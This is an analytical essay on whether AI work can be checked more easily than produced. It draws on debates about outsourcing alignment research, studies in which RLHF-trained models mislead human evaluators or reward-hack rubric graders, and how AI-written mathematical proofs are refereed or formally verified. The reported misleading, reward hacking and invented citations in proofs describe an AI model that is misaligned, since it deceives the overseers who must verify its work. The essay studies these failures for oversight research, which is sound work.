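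Wentworth replied that people pick out such cases. Work that is easy to check is easier to outsource and more likely to be profitable, so it makes up a large share of delegated work. Suppose that 30 out of 100 kinds of work are easy to check, and that people delegate 28 of those but only 7 of the other 70. Then 80% of the delegated kinds are easy to check, compared with 30% of all kinds. Someone who looked only at successful delegation would overestimate how much work is easy to check.

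In the comments on his essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) expects most successful delegation to fall into one of three groups: the buyer could have done the work, the buyer wants something standardised, such as a simple will, or the aim is only to keep up appearances. Jonathan Paulson answered that no individual could design an iPhone, a modern plane or a Tesla from scratch, yet companies make all three. Wentworth replied that the relevant question was whether the person in charge could have done any single piece of the work, and guessed that Steve Jobs basically could. This makes his claim harder to test, because it depends on what an executive could have done.

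Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed products that were hard to engineer but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the astronauts had come back from the moon, and a conventional trial could show that a vaccine worked. DirectedEvolution concluded that someone without expertise can commission a project if its success is easy to evaluate, if they can say what they want and offer a reward for it, and if somebody is able to do it. Wentworth roughly agreed, so much of the disagreement is about how often a project's success is easy to evaluate.

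A smaller case from the same thread shows where the condition can fail. Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, paid someone to write an app to keep track of his customers, and the result was a mess. Simon Fischer objected that people can notice an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had noticed, but couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one beforehand and didn't have the money to keep trying. AI developers are better placed because they can reject a model's work thousands of times at little cost, but rejection corrects only the faults that the overseer notices.

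Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that unnoticed faults are normal. If he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually expect to find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he describes a desk and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and he has to investigate to find out why. He concludes that the easily verified properties usually don't include all the ones that matter. One reader reported the opposite, mostly finding good design features when looking closely at popular products.

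This objection to the first premise is weaker than it seems because, as another commenter pointed out, the buyer who missed the flaw would probably not have made a better desk. Checking can be unreliable and still be easier than making. But an overseer also needs checking to be good enough. If people misjudge 40% of the plans they read and would write a bad plan 70% of the time, Leike's principle holds, but 40% of the training signals are still wrong.

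Wentworth also claims that most real-world problems are outside NP. For example, he can't write down a test that only the best fridge for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. He also gives the example of a product made by 100 workers, which fails if any one of them makes a mistake. If each worker makes a mistake 1% of the time, the product fails about 63% of the time. Learning that it has failed raises the chance that a particular worker made a mistake only from 1% to about 1.6%, so the failure gives almost no information about whose work was bad.

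A commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the sense of complexity theory. We can describe a very slow procedure that would solve even a hard formal problem, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, but nobody can describe one for choosing a fridge. The commenter seems right, so complexity theory can't support or count against Leike's first premise for such choices. We have to judge the premise from experience, which brings back the selection problem.

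### Is alignment research one of those fields?

Leike says he finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. This is some evidence for the second premise, but a promising idea may still be wrong, and the ideas he had in mind presumably came from people trying to be right. A commenter in a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's earlier proposal to build such an AI researcher, objects that selecting strategies because they look good to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

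Whether checking is easier than solving probably varies across alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and suggests using it to help automate more conceptual research. This would replace the second premise with two smaller claims, that part of the field is easy to judge and that progress there makes the rest easier to judge.

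In the discussion of his 2024 post, Wentworth denied claiming that most important properties are hard to check. He argued that a single property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. One candidate he gave is whether the system is strategically deceiving its developers. A commenter replied that deception covers many behaviours, some of which developers can detect, and that each detection gives them evidence about how often their training produces deception. This lowers the risk but doesn't show that the undetected kinds are harmless.

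### Can assistants make up the difference?

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike uses code to illustrate the third premise. People are bad at finding every subtle bug in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real takes much less work than finding it. In complexity theory terms, the second model supplies a certificate that the program has a flaw.

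Wentworth and Christiano argued about this in the comments on the halting post. Christiano first replied that the halting example depends on borderline cases. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The person making it can build a 12-inch pile to be safe, while a checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". But the checker can ask for a taller pile, just as someone who wants a halting program can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

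Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who would look for answers that seem clear but are wrong. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He thought hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing a problem led to a death sentence. Christiano replied that on those terms no one would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching fraud.

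Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Suppose an AI system writes 50 safety reports, each has a 2% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and reviewers catch 80% of such flaws. That catch rate would deter most fraudsters, but the chance that at least one fatal flaw gets through is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%. A company buying office software could accept that risk, but Wentworth is thinking of cases where people can't recover from a single mistake.

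Christiano's second reply resembled Leike's third premise. He wrote that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it has one, and that AI systems can make such claims. He said a good counterexample would be a vulnerability that people couldn't confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

Another commenter asked how the cycle of the assistant naming problems and people fixing them would end, since people eventually need to know that no problems are left. When the assistant reports no problems, that is evidence that none are left, though not proof. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the assistant finds flaws that exist. Suppose that half of all programs have a serious flaw and that the assistant finds and demonstrates 90% of these flaws without false alarms. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw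 falls from 50% to about 9%. If it finds only 10%, or keeps quiet about what it finds, the chance stays near 50%. The third premise therefore requires an assistant that is both able and willing to report problems.

It also needs people to use the reports well. In the 2022 experiment on summaries, critiques from a model helped people find more of the planted flaws, which supports Leike's view. But people still missed more than half of them. Stronger models may write better critiques, but they may also make subtler errors.

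Wentworth doubted that anyone would notice the counterexamples Christiano asked for, because a flaw so well hidden that people reject a correct explanation of it won't appear on any list of known flaws. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that there are none. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code, and at juries, which he took to be poor at following lawyers' arguments. Another commenter thought that juries could be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions.

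Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take 1, 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and for flaws that only experts can confirm. In software, a person who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. In the results he had looked at from a contest for writing code with hidden malicious behaviour, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He had not seen an attack that took a lot of time or expertise to recognise as plausible, but he was interested in finding one.

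Neither had conceded. A commenter then proposed splitting the dispute into two claims, that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming it once found. The commenter thought both were likely true, and they are compatible. The remaining question is how many flaws a capable assistant would miss in work by an equally capable author. That question is empirical, and the thread contains no measurements of it.

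Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 and described the ease of checking as the main difference between his views and Christiano's. He thought Christiano was wrong about it, but still saw a significant chance that people would successfully hand most alignment work to AI. Several readers disputed the description. One said that Christiano thinks checking is *easier* than producing, which is different from thinking that it is easy. Another noted that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after he began working for the US government, so his published writing might be out of date.

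### Verifier's law

In 2025 Wei proposed the verifier's law, under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This law is easy to confuse with Leike's principle. "Proportional" is loose, because verifiability has no unit, but Wei does give five conditions that make a task verifiable. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller hexagons of a fixed size, meets all five. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on problems of this type by proposing many candidates and keeping the ones that scored well. Wei's example of slow checking, whether a new diet is good for people, satisfies the conditions much less well.

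| Wei's condition | Packing 11 hexagons | Judging a new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Roughly, given an agreed measure of health |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Partly, since health varies for other reasons |
| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes | Only after long trials |

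Verifier's law describes what happens in training when a good check exists. It doesn't imply that important tasks have good checks, and Wei doesn't claim that they do. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Leike's argument depends on alignment research in particular being easy enough to judge, so someone could accept verifier's law and still reject Leike's second premise.

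Wei's evidence also has the selection problem that Wentworth found in everyday delegation. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. He adds that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes many verifiable tasks that AI does well on, but few unverifiable ones to compare them with. A proper test of the law would need tasks that are equally hard to solve but differ in how easy they are to check.

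A task can also be verifiable in one respect and not in another. Wei writes that it takes many engineers years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly check that it works. The layperson can check that photos load and messages arrive, but not that private messages stay private. Training a model on the layperson's check would reward it for any site that passes, even one that leaks private messages.

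## Checking answers that were selected to pass the check

A checker's error rate on ordinary answers may be a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model trained on the checker's approval. Such a model resembles a student who hands in thousands of drafts and keeps only the habits that get answers marked correct. A teacher marking ordinary homework mostly sees honest slips, such as a dropped minus sign. The mistakes left in this student's homework are the ones the teacher tends to miss, even though the teacher knows as much as before.

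### How far to trust an accepted answer

The chance that an accepted answer is right depends on three quantities:

- q, the share of candidate answers that are right (the p in the definition of checking difficulty)
- a, the chance that the checker accepts a right answer
- b, the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is the false acceptance rate

Out of N candidates, qN are right, and the checker accepts qaN of those. The other (1 − q)N are wrong, and it accepts (1 − q)bN of those. Therefore:

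share of accepted answers that are right = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The table applies this to 2,000 candidates and a checker that accepts 95% of right answers.

| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Checking difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, b = 0.10 | 950 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% | 7.5% |
| q = 0.05, b = 0.10 | 95 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | 33% | 9.8% |
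| q = 0.5, b = 0.50 | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 66% | 27.5% |

The second case resembles the programming benchmark TACO, where most accepted programs were wrong because the model seldom wrote a correct one. Checking is almost as difficult as in the first case, yet two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Problems that are harder to solve can therefore make supervision unreliable even when the checker stays the same.

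In odds form, the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted is q/(1 − q) multiplied by a/b. The first factor depends on the solver, and the second on how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. For 90% of accepted answers to be right again when q = 0.05, b would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

The formula allows b to change with q, and with human checkers it may. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites earlier research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. People checking a more accurate model could therefore miss a larger share of its errors. If q is 0.99 and b rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the share of accepted answers that are right falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%, but five times as many errors get through.

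### How training raises false acceptance

The third case can arise without intent to deceive. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers contain a blatant error, which the checker always catches, and the other 20% contain a subtle one, which it accepts half the time. Then b is 0.10. Training on the checker's verdicts never rewards blatant errors, so they disappear. Only subtle errors remain, and b rises to 0.50.

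Whether this does harm depends on what replaces the blatant errors. If right answers and subtle errors replace them in their old ratio of five to one, q rises to 83% and the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 90%. The checker then accepts a much larger fraction of wrong answers, but fewer answers are wrong. If only subtle errors replace them, q stays at 50% and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 66%.

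The outcome probably depends on which questions the model can solve. On a question it sometimes gets right, the right answer earns approval 95% of the time and the subtle error 50% of the time, so training favours the right answer. On a question it never gets right, only the subtle error earns approval. Hard problems therefore make right answers rarer and also leave training with nothing to reward except convincing mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI-written research, with training on human feedback leaving errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

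### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

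The training signals were stand-ins for human approval. For the passage questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. That signal had a correlation of 0.59 with real evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

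People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per passage question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
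|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Haste can't explain it either, since evaluators spent about as long on the trained model's answers, or slightly longer. When the researchers trained on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

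The models answered about half of the passage questions correctly. If these false acceptance rates held for all wrong answers, then by the formula at most 68% of accepted answers were right before training on general preferences and at most 59% after it, even if evaluators accepted every right answer.

### Does the result hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it withheld information the model needed. They report that the training code cut the passages so short that, according to a check by GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the passage. On the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

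They repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions couldn't read the passage, and the 2024 paper doesn't mention either restriction.

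The two results fit the argument about solvable questions. In the original setup, the model could seldom work out the right answer, so making better arguments was almost the only way to earn more reward. Once it could read the passage, answering correctly became a better way to earn reward. But when the critics removed the passages again and kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. So the original effect also depended on the older model or on other details of the setup.

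Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain the programming model, or test the other reward model. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large. The 2024 figures are best read as showing what can happen when a model can't find the right answer, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

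Two other studies found a gap between approval and quality. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but made the model's language more misleading. On political questions, vague wording that avoids commitment rose by about 10%. In *RLHS* (2025), human participants in a shopping scenario rated a model trained on immediate feedback 3.74 at first but 2.65 in hindsight, and their first ratings had no significant correlation with how well the model had actually served them. A model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.71 in hindsight. Neither study measured false acceptance of answers that are either right or wrong, so they support the direction of the 2024 result but don't establish its size.

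The clearest recent measurements come from AI checkers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another model marking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Three stronger models acted as referees. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met were rejected by all three referees. This is the share of newly accepted items that were wrong, or one minus the share in the formula.

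With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the wrong share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger checker kept improving. The referees are also models, but they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

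Judges who compared whole answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger checker. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded coverage. A checker can apply its criteria almost perfectly and still select worse answers if the criteria leave out part of what makes an answer good.

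### Critics that point out errors

One way to lower b, the chance that a wrong answer is accepted, is to give the overseer a critic, a model that looks for flaws. In the 2022 experiment on summaries, critiques helped people find more of the planted flaws. If people accept every summary in which they miss the flaw, b falls from 0.73 to 0.55. If half the summaries are right (q = 0.5) and people accept 95% of those (a = 0.95), the share of accepted summaries that are right would rise only from 57% to 63%, even if the critiques never lead people to reject a good summary.

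A critic can be accurate when it rejects a solution and still miss most errors. Xu and colleagues asked two small models to audit their own solutions to olympiad problems, and to reject a solution only if they could name a specific mistake that changed the answer. Of the solutions the models rejected, 96–97% were wrong, but the models rejected only 9–13% of the wrong solutions.

People must also notice when the critic is mistaken. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed verdicts from an AI judge that scores teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. They didn't always act on the errors they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one.

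These experiments used planted errors or errors from models that had not trained against the critic, so they probably show critics at their best. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance for evaluators had not tested it on errors that mislead people.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach trains the solver to produce answers that a weaker checker can verify. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tested a version that also trains the checker. The solver, or prover, was GPT-4o, and the checker, or verifier, was the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Training rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts, but the prover's incentives only partly matched the verifier's, so the verifier had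 to learn which arguments to trust.

After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question a prover over several turns were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because a change to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate. Hammond and Adam-Day also warn that this training can teach the prover to mislead, since it must train against a verifier it can sometimes fool. They cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues in which the honest prover's accuracy and the verifier's resistance to attack both improved over training.

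Showing more working doesn't necessarily make an answer easier to judge. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers caught at least 99% of planted errors however much of the working they saw, but their rejection rate for correct answers rose by 21 percentage points when they saw more. The overseers could see the evidence against each wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how they would cope with hidden errors. In the formula, the extra working lowered a but left b near zero, so the accepted answers were no less trustworthy.

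### Trusting only the rejections

Xu and colleagues trained models only on answers that failed a test, because failing is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than passing is that it is right. Their method makes the model less likely to produce rejected answers and treats accepted ones as unlabelled, so a wrong answer that passes gets no direct reward.

On CodeContests, 20.7% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong before training. Ordinary training, which rewards every pass, raised that share and also raised b, the proportion of wrong programs that pass the tests. Training on failures alone lowered the share to 16.6% and b from 8.7% to 7.6%.

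Which model solves more problems depends on how many attempts each one gets. With one attempt per problem, the model trained the ordinary way solved 37% of the CodeContests problems, and the model trained on failures solved 27%. With 512 attempts, the model trained on failures solved 67% at least once, against 49% for ordinary training and 51% for the original model. The models were trained on the same problems they were tested on, though without access to the full set of tests. On programming problems from other sources, the model trained on failures solved an average of 29% within 16 attempts, against 23% for ordinary training.

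The approach needs a check that catches many errors. On the olympiad problems, where the AI audit flagged few wrong solutions, training on failures scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary training for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other. The approach also needs problems that the model can sometimes solve, and it skips any problem on which all 16 sampled answers fail the check.

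## Mathematics: answer keys, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

How easy it is to tell right from wrong in mathematics depends on whether the solver hands in a final answer, a written proof or a machine-checked proof. Mathematics is known as the subject where this is easiest, but an AI audit that flags about one in ten wrong olympiad solutions is a weak check.

The question "For which primes p is p² + 2 also prime?" has only one answer, p = 3, which gives 3² + 2 = 11. An overseer who already has this answer can mark any reply at a glance.

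If the question also asks for a proof, the overseer has to follow an argument. One valid proof is that a prime other than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so its square leaves a remainder of 1, and adding 2 gives a multiple of 3. That multiple is larger than 3, so it isn't prime. Another student might find that 2, 5, 7, 11 and 13 don't work and conclude that 3 is the only answer, which is correct but doesn't prove it.

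A solver can also write the argument as a formal proof in Lean, so that a computer can check it.

| What the solver hands in | Who or what checks it | Cost of each check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, "3" | A program with a stored key | Seconds | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning led to the right answer |
| A written proof | An expert in the field | Hours or days | The expert misses a flaw |
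| A formal proof | A proof assistant such as Lean | Computer time | The formal statement doesn't match the question |

### Matching an answer to a key

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and the program may run for at most 30 seconds. Marking the answer takes no mathematical skill. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, points out that this way of marking limits the benchmark to problems whose answers take such a simple form.

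The key front-loads the work, in Wei's phrase, and so inherits the labelling difficulty of the problem for its author.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the problems passed a blind peer review, and an early second review of 35 of them found two wrong answers, or about 6%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12 that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42%.

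The 6% and the 42% aren't directly comparable, because the larger figure also covers faults in the wording of questions. Still, experts doing blind reviews had let through many problems that needed repair. Epoch corrected or removed 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest one. The rate may be lower in the hardest tier because authors took more care over those problems, or because their errors are harder to find.

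A wrong answer key mostly causes correct answers to be rejected, just as an overseer's own faulty solution does. Even a perfect solver therefore scores lower, and in training, correct reasoning would go unrewarded.

Wrong answer keys are also hard to notice while models are weak, because people expect the models to fail. When strong models repeatedly agree on an answer that differs from the key, people have a reason to recheck the key. This comparison can't reveal a mistake that the models share with the key.

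### Judging a written proof

Early in 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions marked on final answers alone. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues then had experts grade written proofs by several of these models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model less than 5%. The gap between right answers and valid proofs narrowed quickly in olympiad mathematics. By July 2025 an OpenAI model had earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs.

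Research problems were harder for the models to solve and for people to check. In September 2025 Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi proposed the Gödel Test, which asks whether a model can prove simple conjectures that nobody has proved before. They gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimisation, along with the papers the problems came from. It produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier problems and failed on the other two. For one of the easier problems, its result refuted the conjecture that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. They warned that a false proof could look convincing until someone checked it in detail.

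The First Proof project tests the same ability with problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its pilot round in February 2026, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models including GPT-5.2 Pro gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs were correct. OpenAI also entered an in-house model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of that model's proofs had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

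For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the models themselves and paid for proper refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours and no human help, and produced 39 proofs. Thirty experts graded these, two or three to a proof, without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections, meaning ones the referee would trust a competent specialist to make without a second review.

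Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the best system, which has several language models work together, produced passing proofs for six. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro working alone.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts cost $117. Thirty mathematicians met for two days to referee the round's proofs. If all of them worked both days, that comes to about a day and a half of expert time per proof. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the difficulty of checking the solutions was one of the round's main findings. Some correct proofs were so strangely written that they took a mathematician hours to decipher.

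These figures are consistent with Leike's principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, at least when people do both. The fifth problem took its contributors four to five weeks to solve and the sixth took four to five months, both much longer than the day and a half spent on checking. But an AI system can now produce a proof for a few dollars, so the expert time spent checking it becomes the larger cost.

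The wrong proofs also took different amounts of work to reject. On a geometry problem about four-dimensional boxes, one system began with two false inequalities. A referee can show in one line that they don't hold at every size, because enlarging both boxes by a factor of c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. On the same problem, another system quoted a theorem essentially identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, but a referee has to know the paper or read it to find that out.

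On a probability problem, two systems relied on lemmas that didn't appear in the sources they cited. The referees built a counterexample to a lemma in one proof. A slightly weaker form of a lemma in the other is an open conjecture. The referees could reject that proof without settling the conjecture, because a proof fails if it doesn't justify a step, whether or not the step is true.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones, sometimes calling them standard arguments. A reader who judged the proofs by how careful most steps looked would therefore be misled.

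Experts didn't always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second round into a test for automatic graders. It left out the ten or so proofs from one error-prone system and kept only those on which the referees agreed, which left 16 out of about 29. Some of the disagreements were small, as when one referee called a proof essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions. Thirteen of the 16 proofs were flawed and three were correct.

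In October, First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling these scores with those from the second round, because both the problems and the marking scheme changed.

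One of the changes was a penalty for wrong proofs. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing scored zero. If a right proof earned a full mark and a wrong one lost a full mark, submitting would raise the expected score only when the proof was more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. The penalty accounts for the time referees waste on wrong proofs. It also raises the share of submitted proofs that are correct, so an accepted proof deserves more trust.

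### Automatic referees

If experts are the bottleneck, a model that graded proofs reliably would be valuable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source models, tested 11 models as referees on 200 papers with 717 known issues. The best, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the issues but found every known issue in only 46% of the papers. The second figure is lower because papers have about 3.6 known issues on average, and a referee that finds each issue independently with probability 0.774 would find all 3.6 about 40% of the time.

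Combining referees helped, though all 11 models missed the same 72 issues. The models did worst on claims in the text that went further than the mathematics supported. The average model found 35% of these, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. These figures don't measure false alarms.

*SnapJudge* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol separates flawed proofs from sound ones by having it score the severity of each proof's defects from 0 to 10. The instructions told the model to assume that the proof had some problem, since every published proof skips steps, and to judge how much work the repair would take. The flawed proofs came from withdrawn submissions to a machine learning conference whose reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and the sound ones were proofs that reviewers had described as correct. A flawed proof received a worse score than a sound one with probability 0.81, where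 guessing would give 0.5. The reviewers' verdicts served as the truth, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be the reviewers' mistakes.

An automatic grader can also perform an easier check than readers assume. In the graph memory paper, a second language model compared the system's results on the third-round problems with the published answers. The paper states that these comparisons are not reviews of the proofs. A high score from such a grader would mean only that the system had reached the right conclusions, as with an answer key.

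### Running a formal proof

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A person or an AI system can search for the proof by any method, including guesswork, but must produce a complete formal argument. A small program, the kernel, then checks each step against the rules of logic and a few axioms. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the proof's author. The kernel's false acceptance rate should be close to zero even for proofs that an AI system has optimised to get past it. By contrast, the false acceptance rates of the human evaluators in the previous section rose after training.

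noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) suggests what to inspect in a release of Lean proofs. The proofs should contain no gaps, which Lean allows an author to leave as placeholders. They should use only the standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel should accept them as well. Software can do all of this. The reader must also make sure that the theorem is the right one, and the kernel can't help with that.

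For example, Goldbach's conjecture, a famously hard problem from 1742, concerns even numbers greater than 2. Each of them should be the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Here are two attempts to state it in Lean:

```
Faithful:    ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
Unfaithful:  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

The first line reads "for every whole number n, if n is greater than 2 and even, there are whole numbers p and q, both prime, that add up to n". The second leaves out the requirement that q is prime. Its proof is trivial, because p can be 2 and q can be n − 2. Lean would correctly accept that proof, since the second statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

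Other slips are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If an author writes "x − y = 0" to mean that x and y are equal, the statement also holds when x is 3 and y is 5.

Such slips do more harm when the solver is capable. Suppose that a list of 100 open problems contains four statements that are easy to prove only because they were written incorrectly, and that an AI system proves those four and four of the 96 faithful ones. Lean accepts eight valid proofs, but half of them don't solve the intended problem. A wrong answer key usually causes correct work to be rejected, whereas an unfaithful statement usually makes the problem easier.

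Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. The project behind the Lean language runs a public leaderboard where software verifies submitted proofs, while new problems go through a careful review. A problem there may need about a page of extra definitions, but its proof may be very long.

A formal statement can also be written before anyone has solved the problem, so a benchmark of formal statements can include open problems, which a benchmark with an answer key can't. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open when they were chosen. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a database of such problems, selected them, and the benchmark states each one in Lean.

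Even a valid proof of a faithfully stated problem may not be new. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". A proof checker would not have caught this error, because it doesn't check whether a result is new.

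### The Navier–Stokes claim

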